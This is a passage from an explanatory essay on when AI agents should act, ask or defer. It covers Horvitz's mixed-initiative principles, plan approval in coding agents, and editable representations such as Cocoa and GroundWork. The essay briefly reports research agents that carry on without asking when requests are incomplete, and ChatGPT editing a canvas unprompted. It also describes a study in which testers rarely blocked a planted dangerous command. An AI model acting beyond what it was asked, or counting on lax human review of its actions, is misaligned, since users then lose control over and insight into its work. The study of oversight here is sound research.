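
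Software can catch this by recording which version of step 3 the model read. If the step has changed by the time the agent's edit arrives, the software can hold the edit back and call the model again with the new text. The agent could then see the 50, but it might still add "in each group", because its instructions haven't changed. The disagreement is between the person and the colleague, so it would be more useful to show them both versions of the sentence and let them settle it.

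## Mixed-initiative interfaces: who acts, and when to ask

When a person and an agent change the same sentence, the software has to apply the agent's edit, hold it back or ask someone. An agent working alone on the migraine plan faces a similar choice when the request leaves something open, such as how small a trial can be. It can pick a number, ask, or leave it to the person. Researchers call an interface mixed-initiative if either the person or the system may take the next step, and much of their work is about when the system should take it.

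Research on mixed-initiative interfaces grew out of a dispute over whether software should act on people's behalf or give them better tools for acting themselves.

### Changing a thing and describing it

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term direct manipulation for interfaces in which people act on visible objects instead of typing commands. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) lists his three conditions: the object of interest stays visible; people use physical actions or labelled buttons instead of complex syntax; and each action is quick and reversible, with an effect they can see at once.

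To explain why such interfaces feel easy, Hutchins and colleagues described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between the person's goal and the commands that would achieve it. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether they have succeeded. In one of their examples, someone controls how fast water rises in a tank. If the gauge shows only the current level, they have to keep watching it and compare readings in their head. A display of the rate would give them the answer directly.

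Both gulfs exist in the migraine plan. Suppose a person wants to include an older drug. No step mentions that drug, so they have to work out that lowering the minimum would include it, then guess how low to go. If they type 50, the plan shows the new minimum but not whether the older drug is now included.

Hutchins and colleagues also contrast two metaphors for an interface. In a conversation, people describe what they want to an intermediary, while in a model world they act on objects that behave like the things themselves. When a 1980s computer listed a person's files, it usually printed only their names, and acting on a name had no effect on the file. In a model world, moving the name would move the file. Hutchins and colleagues point out that many text editors already work this way when the task is arranging characters.

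By that standard, a draft is a model world, but a plan is more like the list of file names. Because people edit both with the same keys, they may feel they control a plan directly when they have only given an instruction.

Hutchins and colleagues thought that a script was often better than direct manipulation for repetitive work, and that direct manipulation had trouble distinguishing one object from a whole class of objects. A person could drag each suitable trial into a folder, but an instruction to include trials with "at least 50 patients" also covers trials that nobody has found yet.

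### The argument over software agents

At two conferences in 1997, Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who built software agents (at the time, programs that acted for a user without a language model). In the excerpts published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), they disagree less than the title suggests.

Shneiderman wanted people to understand what was on the screen, feel in control, predict what the system would do, and take responsibility for what they did with it. He showed a program that displayed about 1,500 films as coloured dots, which people filtered with sliders. Another display plotted 4,700 cases of young offenders. Odd lines on the plot looked like a bug but turned out to be groups of people brought in on the same day after drug busts. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might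 spot.

Maes argued that people with too much to do have to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't fix it. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to offer a U2 album at $12, accept no less than $9, and wait until near the end of two months to lower the price. Those instructions amount to a short plan, and the student would not have to haggle.

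She also called the two approaches complementary, since people with an agent still need a good interface for doing things themselves. She thought much of the disagreement came from the problems they had chosen, as Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data and she designed for untrained people using the web.

During one of the debates, a man took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. Almost all were blurred, because he didn't know the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman thought he, the photographer and the manufacturer might each deserve part of the blame. Responsibility is just as hard to divide when an agent chooses a bad minimum and a person approves the plan containing it.

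### LookOut

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, tried to combine automation with direct manipulation. His paper lists twelve principles, and three of them bear most directly on editable documents:

- **Refining results.** Designers should assume that people will often want to complete or correct what an agent produces.
- **Doing less under uncertainty.** An agent that is unsure should do a smaller part of the job correctly, so that people have less to undo.
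- **Remembering recent interaction.** A system should keep track of what has just happened, so that people can refer back to it naturally.

Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft applied the principles in LookOut, an addition to the email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut checked it for signs of a meeting. It worked out the date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The user could edit its guesses and save the result. The appointment was a small intermediate document, produced more than two decades before ChatGPT's canvas.

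LookOut could work out that "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. If it couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz points out that even a wrong guess put the user in roughly the right part of the calendar.

For the migraine plan, doing less might mean searching first, then showing the user that 14 trials have at least 100 patients and 22 have at least 50, and letting them choose the minimum. Language models don't do this automatically. When LookOut had low confidence, it showed a whole week instead of an appointment, so the user could see that it was uncertain. An agent would have to mark the 100-patient minimum as a guess.

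LookOut also had to estimate whether the user wanted an appointment at all. Its developers trained a text classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier kept learning from whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. LookOut waited longer to offer help with long messages, because people spent more time on them before they wanted help. In one mode, an animated character asked questions aloud. It waited longer for an answer if the software detected the user saying "hmmm", and if nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

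Horvitz doesn't report how often LookOut guessed correctly or compare it with using Outlook alone. The paper's most lasting contribution is its method for deciding when the system should act.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to add a minimum of 100 patients to the migraine plan. In Horvitz's notation, A means that the system acts and ¬A that it doesn't. G means that the person has the goal in question, which here is to leave out small trials, and ¬G means that they don't. Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, u, between 0 and 1, for how good it is for the person. The utilities in this example are invented:

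| | Person wants small trials left out (G) | Person wants them included (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent adds the minimum (A) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Agent adds no minimum (¬A) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the person has the goal. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

EU(A) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

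EU(¬A) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

If p is 0.4, adding the minimum has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52. Adding nothing has 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.70, so the agent should add nothing.

The threshold, p*, is the probability at which the two options are equally good. Setting the equations equal and collecting the terms gives:

p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

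The first bracket is the gain from acting when the person wants it, which is 0.6 in this example. The second is the loss from acting when they don't, which is 0.7. Solving for p* gives:

p* = loss ÷ (gain + loss) = 0.7 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.54

The agent should add the minimum only if it is more than 54% sure that the person wants one.

Suppose the person can edit the plan before the agent starts. Deleting an unwanted minimum takes a few seconds, so the utility of an unwanted action might rise from 0.2 to 0.7. The loss falls to 0.2, and p* becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An agent that is 40% sure should now go ahead. Horvitz also uses a graph to show that the threshold for acting falls when a mistake does less harm.

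This assumes that the person notices the minimum. If they don't, the older drug is missing from the summary, just as it would be if they couldn't edit the plan, and the utility is still 0.2. If they notice half the time, the average is 0.45 and p* is about 0.43. If they never notice, p* is back to 0.54. But someone who never notices may also publish the summary, and if that outcome has a utility of 0, p* rises to 0.60.

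Horvitz treats asking as another option with its own utilities. A question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, but is less helpful than doing what they want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that asking about small trials has a utility of 0.9 if the person wants them left out and 0.8 if they don't. Without an editable plan, the agent should add nothing when p is below 0.17, ask when it is between 0.17 and 0.86, and act above that. If the person can edit the plan and always notices mistakes, the agent should act instead of asking once p passes 0.50. If they notice half the mistakes, it should keep asking until p passes 0.78.

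Developers who expect people to correct a plan therefore have good reason to make their agents ask fewer questions, but that reason weakens when people read the plan less carefully.

### When ChatGPT opened a canvas

When OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use canvas, it had to teach the model which requests called for a separate document. OpenAI wanted the model to open one for "Write a blog post about the history of coffee beans" but not for "Help me cook a new recipe for dinner".

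After training, the model opened canvas correctly in 83% of writing cases and 94% of coding cases. OpenAI compared it with an untrained GPT-4o given only instructions about when to open canvas, and noted that the baseline's results depended heavily on how those instructions were worded.

For writing, OpenAI gave priority to opening canvas when people needed it, even if it sometimes opened when they didn't. For coding, it deliberately biased the model against opening canvas, to avoid disrupting its heaviest users. In Horvitz's terms, the threshold for acting was higher in coding because an unwanted action did more harm. OpenAI doesn't describe calculating any utilities, though, and the 83% accuracy figure doesn't measure how much the errors annoyed people.

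The model also had to decide how much to change. OpenAI trained it to make a targeted edit when the user had selected text, and otherwise to favour rewriting. It did 18% better on this choice than GPT-4o with instructions alone. Selecting text is good evidence of what the person wants changed, so a small edit makes sense. Favouring a rewrite without that evidence fits less well with the principle of doing less under uncertainty. A rewrite also makes an unwanted change harder to notice, which in Horvitz's calculation is a reason for the system to be more cautious.

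### Cocoa

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets people choose who carries out each step of a plan, whereas LookOut and canvas made that choice for them, one request at a time. Cocoa is a document editor for scientists with a built-in agent. When a researcher highlights a question in their notes, the agent offers several plans for answering it. The chosen plan appears in the document as a list, which the researcher can edit like any other.

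Each step in Cocoa has a switch that assigns it to the agent or to the researcher. The researcher can run the steps one at a time or all together, and the agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. The agent's results open in a side panel, where the researcher can remove irrelevant papers or add ones the agent missed before the next step uses them. If the researcher edits a step so heavily that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces those later steps with new suggestions.

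In a lab study, 16 researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students, separately used Cocoa and a chat window beside an ordinary document editor. They spent about 25 minutes with each, working on open questions from their own projects. Both setups used the same GPT-4o agent with the same tools for searching papers.

| Measure | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median out of 5) | 4 | 3 |
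| Easy to use (median out of 5) | 4 | 4.5 |
| Useful overall (median out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Time spent reading results | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Time spent correcting results or doing steps | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Time spent planning | 21.5% | 17.4% |

Only the differences in steering, reading and correcting were statistically significant. Every participant rated Cocoa at least as easy to steer as the chat. One explained that when a chat goes wrong, there are no concrete steps to go back to. Another ran the steps one by one because changing an early result later would mean rerunning everything after it.

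These results support the principle of letting people refine an agent's work, with two reservations. The chat never showed an editable plan, so the plan's effect can't be separated from that of the side panel or the switches. People also found Cocoa easier to steer but didn't find its results more useful. Feng and colleagues suggest that usefulness also depended on other things, such as how much someone had already thought about the question.

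Participants edited about a third of the steps they completed (28 of 86). Feng and colleagues infer that people accepted most steps as the agent wrote them, but this doesn't show that the steps were good.

In the lab, most people gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they were short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, including close reading and decisions about strategy. One often kept the last step, which concerned the project's main new idea, because "no one has [done it] before so I don't trust the agent". This division of labour took several days to appear, so a short test of an editable plan may underestimate how much people want to do themselves.

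### Approving a plan before the work starts

Current products mostly offer something simpler than Cocoa. The agent writes a plan, and the person approves it or sends it back. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, Snowflake's documentation for its coding agent, describes a mode in which the agent can read files and ask questions but can't change anything. The user reviews the plan before the agent writes any code.

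Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude explores the files and writes a plan, and in most sessions the software blocks edits to the code until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and let Claude work without interruption, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and tell Claude what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. In its training material, Anthropic recommends reviewing the design while changing course "is still a matter of editing a document".

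People do seem to use this chance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a particular action, such as running a command. The gap suggests that people treat a plan as something to discuss. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because most commands are probably harmless, and rejecting a plan may just be how someone adds a preference they hadn't mentioned.

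They rarely treat permission requests that way. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate model that automatically checks commands blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic checks.

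If people noticed an unwanted minimum in the migraine plan as rarely as that, being able to edit the plan would hardly matter. In the invented example, p* would be 0.51, compared with 0.54 when nobody can edit the plan. People probably read a plan more carefully than their fiftieth permission request, but user studies with flawed plans would need to measure how well they find the mistakes.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. This mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, though people can still ask for a plan first. This gives the agent more of the initiative, and people take it back mainly by interrupting.

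Experienced users had already been moving in this direction. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works when the problem is easy to see, such as a failed test, but a person has no reason to step in if the agent leaves out a 64-patient trial without saying so.

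### Estimating what someone wants

Horvitz's calculation requires a value for each outcome and the probability that the person has a certain goal. LookOut had to estimate that probability for one goal in one setting, and it could learn from labelled emails. A research agent may have to guess dozens of unstated preferences in a request it has never seen before.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied how often people leave such preferences out. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and selected those in which the researcher had reworded the request after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request contained information missing from the first. The most common omission was scope, such as a time period or population, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer. Because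 the sample includes only reworded requests, the figure overstates how often requests in general are incomplete.

They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three research agents. For example, a question about home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic might lose its reference to the pandemic. The agents' answers to the incomplete questions met the original needs significantly less well, even when only one important detail was missing. The agents often failed to detect the missing information, and when they did, they often carried on without asking for it. Their searches drew less on the words of the request and more on what the models had learned in training.

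The cited evidence supported answers to incomplete questions about as well as it supported answers to complete ones. This makes the mistake hard to spot by checking the citations. A migraine summary could be accurate about every trial it includes and still leave out the drug the person cared about.

Several research groups are trying to give language models a better rule for when to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model rates how incomplete a request is from 0 to 1 before each action, and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. The instructions describe 0.5 as the point where "you would be guessing on their behalf". This resembles Horvitz's threshold, but the rating is the model's own judgement, whereas LookOut used a classifier trained on examples. The rating also measures only how much is missing, not how much a wrong guess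 would matter, so a missing font and a missing dose could get the same rating.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve what it does next. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), which cites Horvitz's principles, also measures a question by how much its answer helps, and accounts for how much questioning people will tolerate. Under either approach, an agent should ask about the minimum trial size only if the answer could change the review, so it wouldn't need to ask if every trial had more than 100 patients.

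Better questions don't help much when people don't yet know what they want. In Horvitz's equations, the person already has a goal and the system has to infer it. Feng and colleagues found that researchers often became clearer about what they wanted to explore after seeing the results of the first few steps. Some of the details people added in Wen and colleagues' conversations may have emerged the same way. The person reviewing migraine drugs might have no opinion about small trials until they see which drugs the cutoff of 100 removes. For them, a first attempt they can change is more useful than being asked about trial size beforehand.

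The agent also has to estimate how much harm its mistakes would do. Anthropic's automatic checker handles one class of mistakes by blocking actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own system. It spotted dangerous commands much better than people did. But choosing 100 instead of 50 doesn't delete or leak anything, so it falls outside what such a checker is designed to block. How much harm that choice does depends on why the person wanted the review.

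LookOut dealt with this by letting users set the utilities or choose the thresholds for asking and acting. Few people would want to fill in a table of utilities for a migraine review, but they could get much of the benefit by adding a line to the plan such as "Ask me before a rule removes every trial of a drug". That line would identify the mistake that mattered most, and the agent wouldn't have to guess why.

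## Representations both sides can use: shared formats and boundary objects

A line such as "Ask me before a rule removes every trial of a drug" helps only if the agent applies it roughly as the person meant it. Two bodies of research suggest that this takes different amounts of shared understanding. The computer scientist Jeffrey Heer wants people and programs to work on a shared representation, a description of a task that both can create, interpret and change. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer found that groups can cooperate through a boundary object, which they can all use without agreeing on what it means.

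Heer's idea supports using a strict format for the migraine plan, so that changing the minimum has one definite effect. Star and Griesemer's case suggests that a looser plan can also work, as long as someone sorts out the misunderstandings.

### Heer's three systems

Heer (2019), in *Agency plus Automation*, argued that the long focus on full automation had led people to neglect systems that add to human intellectual work. He described three such systems, for cleaning data, exploring charts and translating text.

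Wrangler, a data-cleaning tool, turns examples into rules. Suppose a column in a spreadsheet of migraine trials contains entries like "drug A, 64 patients", and the person highlights the 64. Wrangler suggests rules such as "extract the number before 'patients'" and previews what each would do to the whole table. The person can accept a rule or edit its details. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman pointed out that direct manipulation has trouble with whole classes of objects. Wrangler avoids this problem by letting people point at one case and then choose the general rule.

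Each rule is a statement in a small language for changing tables. A person can read it as a sentence, and the program can run it exactly. Heer's slides, *Interactive Data Analysis*, report a comparison of Wrangler with Excel for extracting values, filling gaps and reshaping a table. By median time, people were at least twice as fast with Wrangler on all three tasks, and they used its suggestions and previews heavily.

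In the chart tool Voyager, the shared representation is a short specification of which column goes on which axis and what kind of mark to draw. If the person plots the dose of each drug, the program can add another column to the specification and suggest a chart of dose against monthly migraine days. The person can then change any part of the suggested chart with the same options the program used to make it.

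The software designer Andy Matuschak sums up Heer's principle as using representations that either side can create, that people can adapt and that the machine can understand. In Wrangler, "understand" means little more than running the rule correctly. If the person changes "patients" to "participants", the rule picks out different entries, and anyone who knows the language can predict which. Step 3 of the migraine plan is in ordinary English, and no program defines which patients it covers. An AI plan can therefore look like a shared representation but lack the predictable effect that made Wrangler's rules dependable. Whether the model's work follows the plan at all is a separate question.

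### Translators and machine drafts

In the translation system, the person and the program both work directly on the translated sentence. Of the three cases, this one has the best experimental evidence, though the evidence dates from before language models became the dominant method of machine translation.

Green, Heer and Manning, in *Natural Language Translation at the Intersection of AI and HCI* (2015), trace the idea to 1951, when the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed having a human edit the text before or after the machine translated it. Early attempts went badly. In 1962 a project at Georgetown University found that correcting a machine's translation cost more and took slightly longer than translating in the usual way.

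By 2012 machine-translated drafts were much better. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each translated 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, some from scratch and the rest by correcting a draft from Google Translate. The translators did not know where the drafts came from, and one praised them as "far better than the ones of Google".

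In all three languages, translators worked faster when they started from a machine draft. Online raters also ranked the corrected translations higher than the unaided ones, which surprised the researchers. But the corrected translations stayed closer to the machine's wording. The translators typed less and paused for longer, which suggests that they spent more time judging text and less time composing it. Someone who corrects an agent's migraine summary will probably also keep wording and structure that they wouldn't have chosen, which is harmless if the draft is good.

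A second experiment, reported in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2014), compared correcting a finished draft with working alongside live suggestions. The researchers built an editor that showed a complete machine translation in grey. As the translator typed, it revised the rest of the sentence to fit and offered a menu of up to four ways to continue. For each of two language pairs, 16 professional translators worked through about 3,000 words of software, medical and news text, a slightly demanding day's work.

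| Comparison | Languages | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a draft, compared with unaided work (2013) | English to Arabic, French and German | Faster in all three | Better in all three |
| Suggestions, compared with correcting a draft (2014) | French to English | 18.7% slower (54.6 seconds per sentence against 46.0) | Significantly better |
| Suggestions, compared with correcting a draft (2014) | English to German | 22.1% slower (63.3 seconds against 51.8) | No significant difference |

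Neither experiment compared suggestions with unaided work. The translators in the second experiment already knew how to correct drafts but were new to the suggestions, and many thought that with practice they could have become as fast using suggestions as they were correcting drafts.

Green and colleagues also used the corrections to adjust the translation program. They measured how much of each draft people had to edit, on a scale where lower is better. For English to German, learning from the final texts that people wrote with suggestions lowered the score only from 44.05 to 43.99. When the program also learned from the editor's logs, which included matches between source and translated words, the score fell to 42.35. A record of how a person reached the final text can therefore be useful to a program. In the migraine plan, a history showing that someone typed 60 before settling on 50 would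 give an agent more information than the 50 alone, though the agent would still have to guess why the person changed it.

These numbers come from translation programs long since surpassed, so they don't show how much time a draft saves now. It is more instructive that between 1962 and 2012, much the same arrangement of person and machine went from wasting time to saving it. The researchers attribute this partly to better drafts and partly to better experiments. The results of a study of an editable document therefore depend partly on the model that wrote it.

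### An argument as a graph

GroundWork applies something like Heer's principle to a language model. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, describe a system for building arguments from a collection of documents. It uses six roles from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The examples here are invented for the migraine review:

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
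| Claim | States the conclusion | The older drug reduces migraine days in adults |
| Grounds | Give evidence for the claim | Three trials found fewer migraine days with the drug |
| Warrant | Explains why the evidence counts | Trials with at least 50 patients are large enough to trust |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | A guide to methods for medical reviews |
| Qualifier | Limits the claim | Only for people with frequent migraines |
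| Rebuttal | States when the claim may fail | Small trials with poor results may never have reached a journal |

The migraine plan's table had no place for the reason behind the minimum of 50. In GroundWork, that reason would be a warrant with its own box on the screen. A colleague who thinks 50 is too low could question the warrant and still accept the results of the three trials.

GroundWork stores an argument as a typed graph, a set of boxes and links that each have a type. The types limit how boxes can be linked. For example, backing can support a warrant but can't link directly to a claim. If someone tries an operation that breaks a rule, the graph doesn't change, so the software enforces the rule much as the poles did in Zhang and Norman's ring puzzle.

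The graph has two layers. A language model extracts claims, evidence and other pieces from the documents into a layer that nobody can change during the analysis. The person then builds an argument in a second layer by bringing in extracted pieces or writing new ones. If the model has misread a document, the person can reject the resulting piece in their own argument without changing the record of what the model extracted.

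Vink and colleagues list 13 core operations on the argument. People can perform 12 of them, such as adding a piece, linking two pieces, deleting one, marking one as questioned or setting evidence aside. The model can perform only one, recording a result. That result may be a proposed change to the argument, but it has no effect until a person uses the "promote" operation.

Suppose the person asks for objections to the claim about the older drug. The model proposes the rebuttal about unpublished trials, and the person can reword it, promote it or ignore it. If they then set aside the smallest trial to see whether the claim still holds, the software marks any earlier summary that depended on that trial as out of date, and the model writes a new judgement from the revised argument.

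This rule would have helped the screenwriter who complained that ChatGPT edited their canvas when they were only discussing a change. But people who approve dozens of proposals in a session might start approving them without considering them carefully, as users did with permission requests in Claude Code.

Vink and colleagues demonstrate the system with scenarios they wrote themselves. In one, a researcher asks whether redesigned versions of a cancer drug help patients. The model finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and four against, but when the researcher colours the pieces by source, she sees that 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. The warrant for going from mice to people appears in none of the papers, so GroundWork marks it as inferred. The researcher then narrows the claim to mice. This scenario shows what someone could do with the graph, but not whether a real user would think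 to colour the pieces.

### Where the experts' work didn't fit

Vink and colleagues also showed GroundWork to four people from their professional networks: a data analyst at a consultancy, a start-up executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. In a video call of about an hour, an interviewer asked each person about their usual work and then demonstrated the system on an example. Nobody used it for a project of their own, and the study didn't compare it with another tool.

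All four recognised the parts of an argument. The immunologist said that "you can see every one of these node types in immunology". In Toulmin's model, backing supports a warrant and grounds support a claim. But the executive described backing as a personal store of knowledge, and grounds as a stimulus, such as a conversation or a new question. The executive could probably have used the graph with these meanings for some time before anyone noticed the difference.

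They also work in different orders. The lawyer usually starts with a claim and looks for material, while the analyst starts out knowing little and adds pieces until a picture emerges. GroundWork allows both because people can build the graph in any order.

Its treatment of evidence fitted less well, because a link can record that a source supports a claim but not how much the source should count. For the lawyer, a Supreme Court ruling can outweigh any number of rulings from lower courts. The immunologist wanted to know whether a paper had been through peer review, and the analyst worried about combining a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019. The same problem would arise in the migraine review if four weak trials supported a drug and one excellent trial didn't, since a count of four to one in the drug's favor would be accurate but misleading.

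The analyst's more basic objection was that sorting documents by hand was "my way of learning to understand those documents", and a system that produced the structure automatically would take over that process. The lawyer also wanted room to "play around with things". Kirsh made a similar point about people who sketch their own triangles. Vink and colleagues suggest that a system could build only part of the structure and leave the rest to the person, but they haven't tested this.

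### Graphing the person's reasons

In *CogInstrument*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) try to capture the reasoning of the person making a plan, whereas the graph in GroundWork holds arguments from documents. As someone chats about a trip, the system extracts their beliefs, preferences, constraints and facts, and links the ones that depend on each other. For instance, group size might limit the type of accommodation, which in turn affects the budget. The person can edit any item or link. As in GroundWork, the assistant's suggestions count as part of the person's reasoning only after the person confirms them.

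Twelve experienced users of language models tried CogInstrument and an ordinary chat that ran on the same model, GPT-5.3. They used one system to plan two trips and the other to plan a fitness routine and a course of study. Partway through each task, a researcher introduced three conflicting constraints to make them revise their plans.

On a questionnaire of 17 statements, participants rated CogInstrument 5.80 out of 7 on average and the chat 3.34. The largest difference was in how well they felt the system captured what their preferences depended on (5.97 for CogInstrument and 2.89 for the chat). One participant fixed a misunderstanding by changing a link from "constraint" to "support". Some participants hardly edited the graph and kept typing, but they looked at it to check whether the model was still following their priorities.

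The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because Wang and colleagues wrote the questionnaire to match the features they had designed. A standard usability questionnaire found no significant difference, and people reported higher mental demand with CogInstrument. The researchers did not measure whether the plans were better or whether the graphs matched what people had said. The study therefore supports the idea that a graph requires more thought but makes people feel better able to correct a model. It does not establish whether they actually were better able to correct it.

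### A specification for a lesson

ViviDoc comes closer to Wrangler, because part of its format describes something that a program will run. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating ViviDoc*, built it to produce interactive lessons for web pages. One agent writes a specification, a teacher can edit it, and another agent turns it into text and code. The specification for each interactive figure has four parts:

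- **State** lists the variables. In a lesson on pi, the reader sets a circle's radius with a slider from 0.5 to 5, and the page works out the circumference and diameter.
- **Render** describes what appears on the screen, here a circle and its measurements.
- **Transition** describes what happens when the reader does something, such as dragging the slider.
- **Constraint** states what the reader should notice, which is that the circumference divided by the diameter is always about 3.14.

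A teacher who wants larger circles can change the 5 to 10 without editing the code. The agent still has to write code that enforces the new limit, but anyone can test the code by dragging the slider. Checking whether an agent counted the right patients is much harder.

In a blind comparison, three experts rated ViviDoc's lessons on ten topics against lessons that the same model wrote in a single attempt. ViviDoc's lessons scored 4.17 out of 5 for content, compared with 2.07, and 4.00 for the quality of the interaction, compared with 2.40. But no person edited the specifications in this test. The gain came from the automated steps, which included planning, writing in stages, retrying after errors and an automatic check, and the test can't separate their effects.

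Writing a plan down may help the system that carries it out, even if nobody else reads it. There is much less evidence that people benefit from editing the specification. Three participants made three lessons each and rated the editing 4.33 out of 5 for intuitiveness. One said it was the first time they could decide how an interaction worked without writing code.

### The same change in prose, an outline and a graph

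Stricter formats have costs, and HCI researchers have a useful vocabulary for them. Thomas Green and Marian Petre (1996) developed a set of "cognitive dimensions" for comparing programming languages, which also works for other kinds of notation. Three of the dimensions matter most here:

- **Viscosity** is the effort it takes to make a change.
- **Hidden dependencies** are links between parts that a reader can't see.
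- **Premature commitment** means having to decide something before you have the information to decide it well.

Green and Petre found that changing one program took several times longer in LabVIEW, where programs are diagrams of boxes and wires, than in the text language Basic. Much of the extra work was rearranging the diagram.

Here is how the three dimensions apply when the person lowers the minimum in the migraine plan from 100 to 50. The paragraph is the earlier version that mentioned the minimum twice, and the graph is an imagined one with a box for each rule and result:

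| Dimension | Paragraph | Numbered outline | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | Find and change two numbers, then reconsider the claim about reliability | Change one number | Change one number, and perhaps some links |
| Hidden dependencies | The second number, and the effect on which drugs qualify | The effect of step 3 on step 5 | Few, if someone has drawn the right links |
| Premature commitment | Little | The order of the steps | What type of box the minimum is, and what depends on it |

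The graph looks best for this edit because the software could follow the links and mark every result that needs rechecking. It looks worse if the person wants an exception, such as requiring at least 50 patients but accepting smaller trials of the older drug if there are no larger ones. That takes one more clause in the paragraph, but in a graph somebody must first decide whether the exception is a new rule, a qualifier or a link between two rules. Vink and colleagues acknowledge that GroundWork has only limited support for conditional claims.

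A language model makes prose much less viscous. If someone asks it to lower the minimum throughout, it can find both numbers in the paragraph and reword the sentence about reliability. But the dependencies are still as hard to see as before, and the person now has to check a rewritten paragraph. The advantage of a graph therefore shifts from making changes to checking them.

This suggests using both structured fields and prose. The minimum could have its own field, linked to every step that uses it, because a lot depends on it and it is easy to state exactly. The reason for it could stay in prose, where the writer doesn't have to label "low enough to keep the older drug in" as a warrant or a qualifier.

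### Animals, maps and field notes

Star and Griesemer (1989) studied people who worked together with much less agreement than Heer's principle seems to require. Their case was the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how changing environments shape evolution. Annie Alexander, who paid for much of the work, wanted to record California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors enjoyed the work and cared about conservation, trappers wanted to be paid, and the university's administrators wanted a respected research institution.

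All of them dealt with the museum's specimens or its collection. A trapper could treat a dead animal as something to sell, while Grinnell treated it as evidence of which species lived in a particular place on a particular date. They never had to settle which view was right. Similarly, collectors and biologists used the same outline of California, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' showed ecological zones.

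Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that are flexible enough for different groups to use in their own ways, but stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing.

Step 3 of the migraine plan could be a boundary object too. A doctor might read "at least 50 patients" as a way to keep an older drug in the review. A statistician might read it as a limit on how imprecise a trial can be, and the agent's software might use it to filter a list. All three can work with the step, and most trials will be kept or excluded the same way under any of these readings. Getting everyone to agree on the purpose of every line would take time and might not improve the plan.

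The museum still needed agreement on some things, so Grinnell gave collectors detailed instructions for preserving animals and for recording where, when and in what surroundings they had found them. A trapper could ignore the theory of evolution, but Grinnell had little use for a skin without a recorded place and date. These standard forms were a small shared format in Heer's sense, covering the few facts everyone's work depended on.

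People also had to handle cases that didn't fit. If a specimen arrived damaged or its notes were incomplete, someone at the museum could write back, refuse it or offer different terms. A collector could object that the instructions were too much trouble. Star and Griesemer's case is therefore weak support for giving people and machines a vague document and expecting it to work on its own.

Wang and colleagues call the graph in CogInstrument a boundary object, but they designed it to give a person and a model one shared account of the person's reasoning, which is much closer to Heer's idea. The label "backing" is a better example of a boundary object because it seemed usable under two definitions, one of them the executive's own.

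### Who sorts out the misfits

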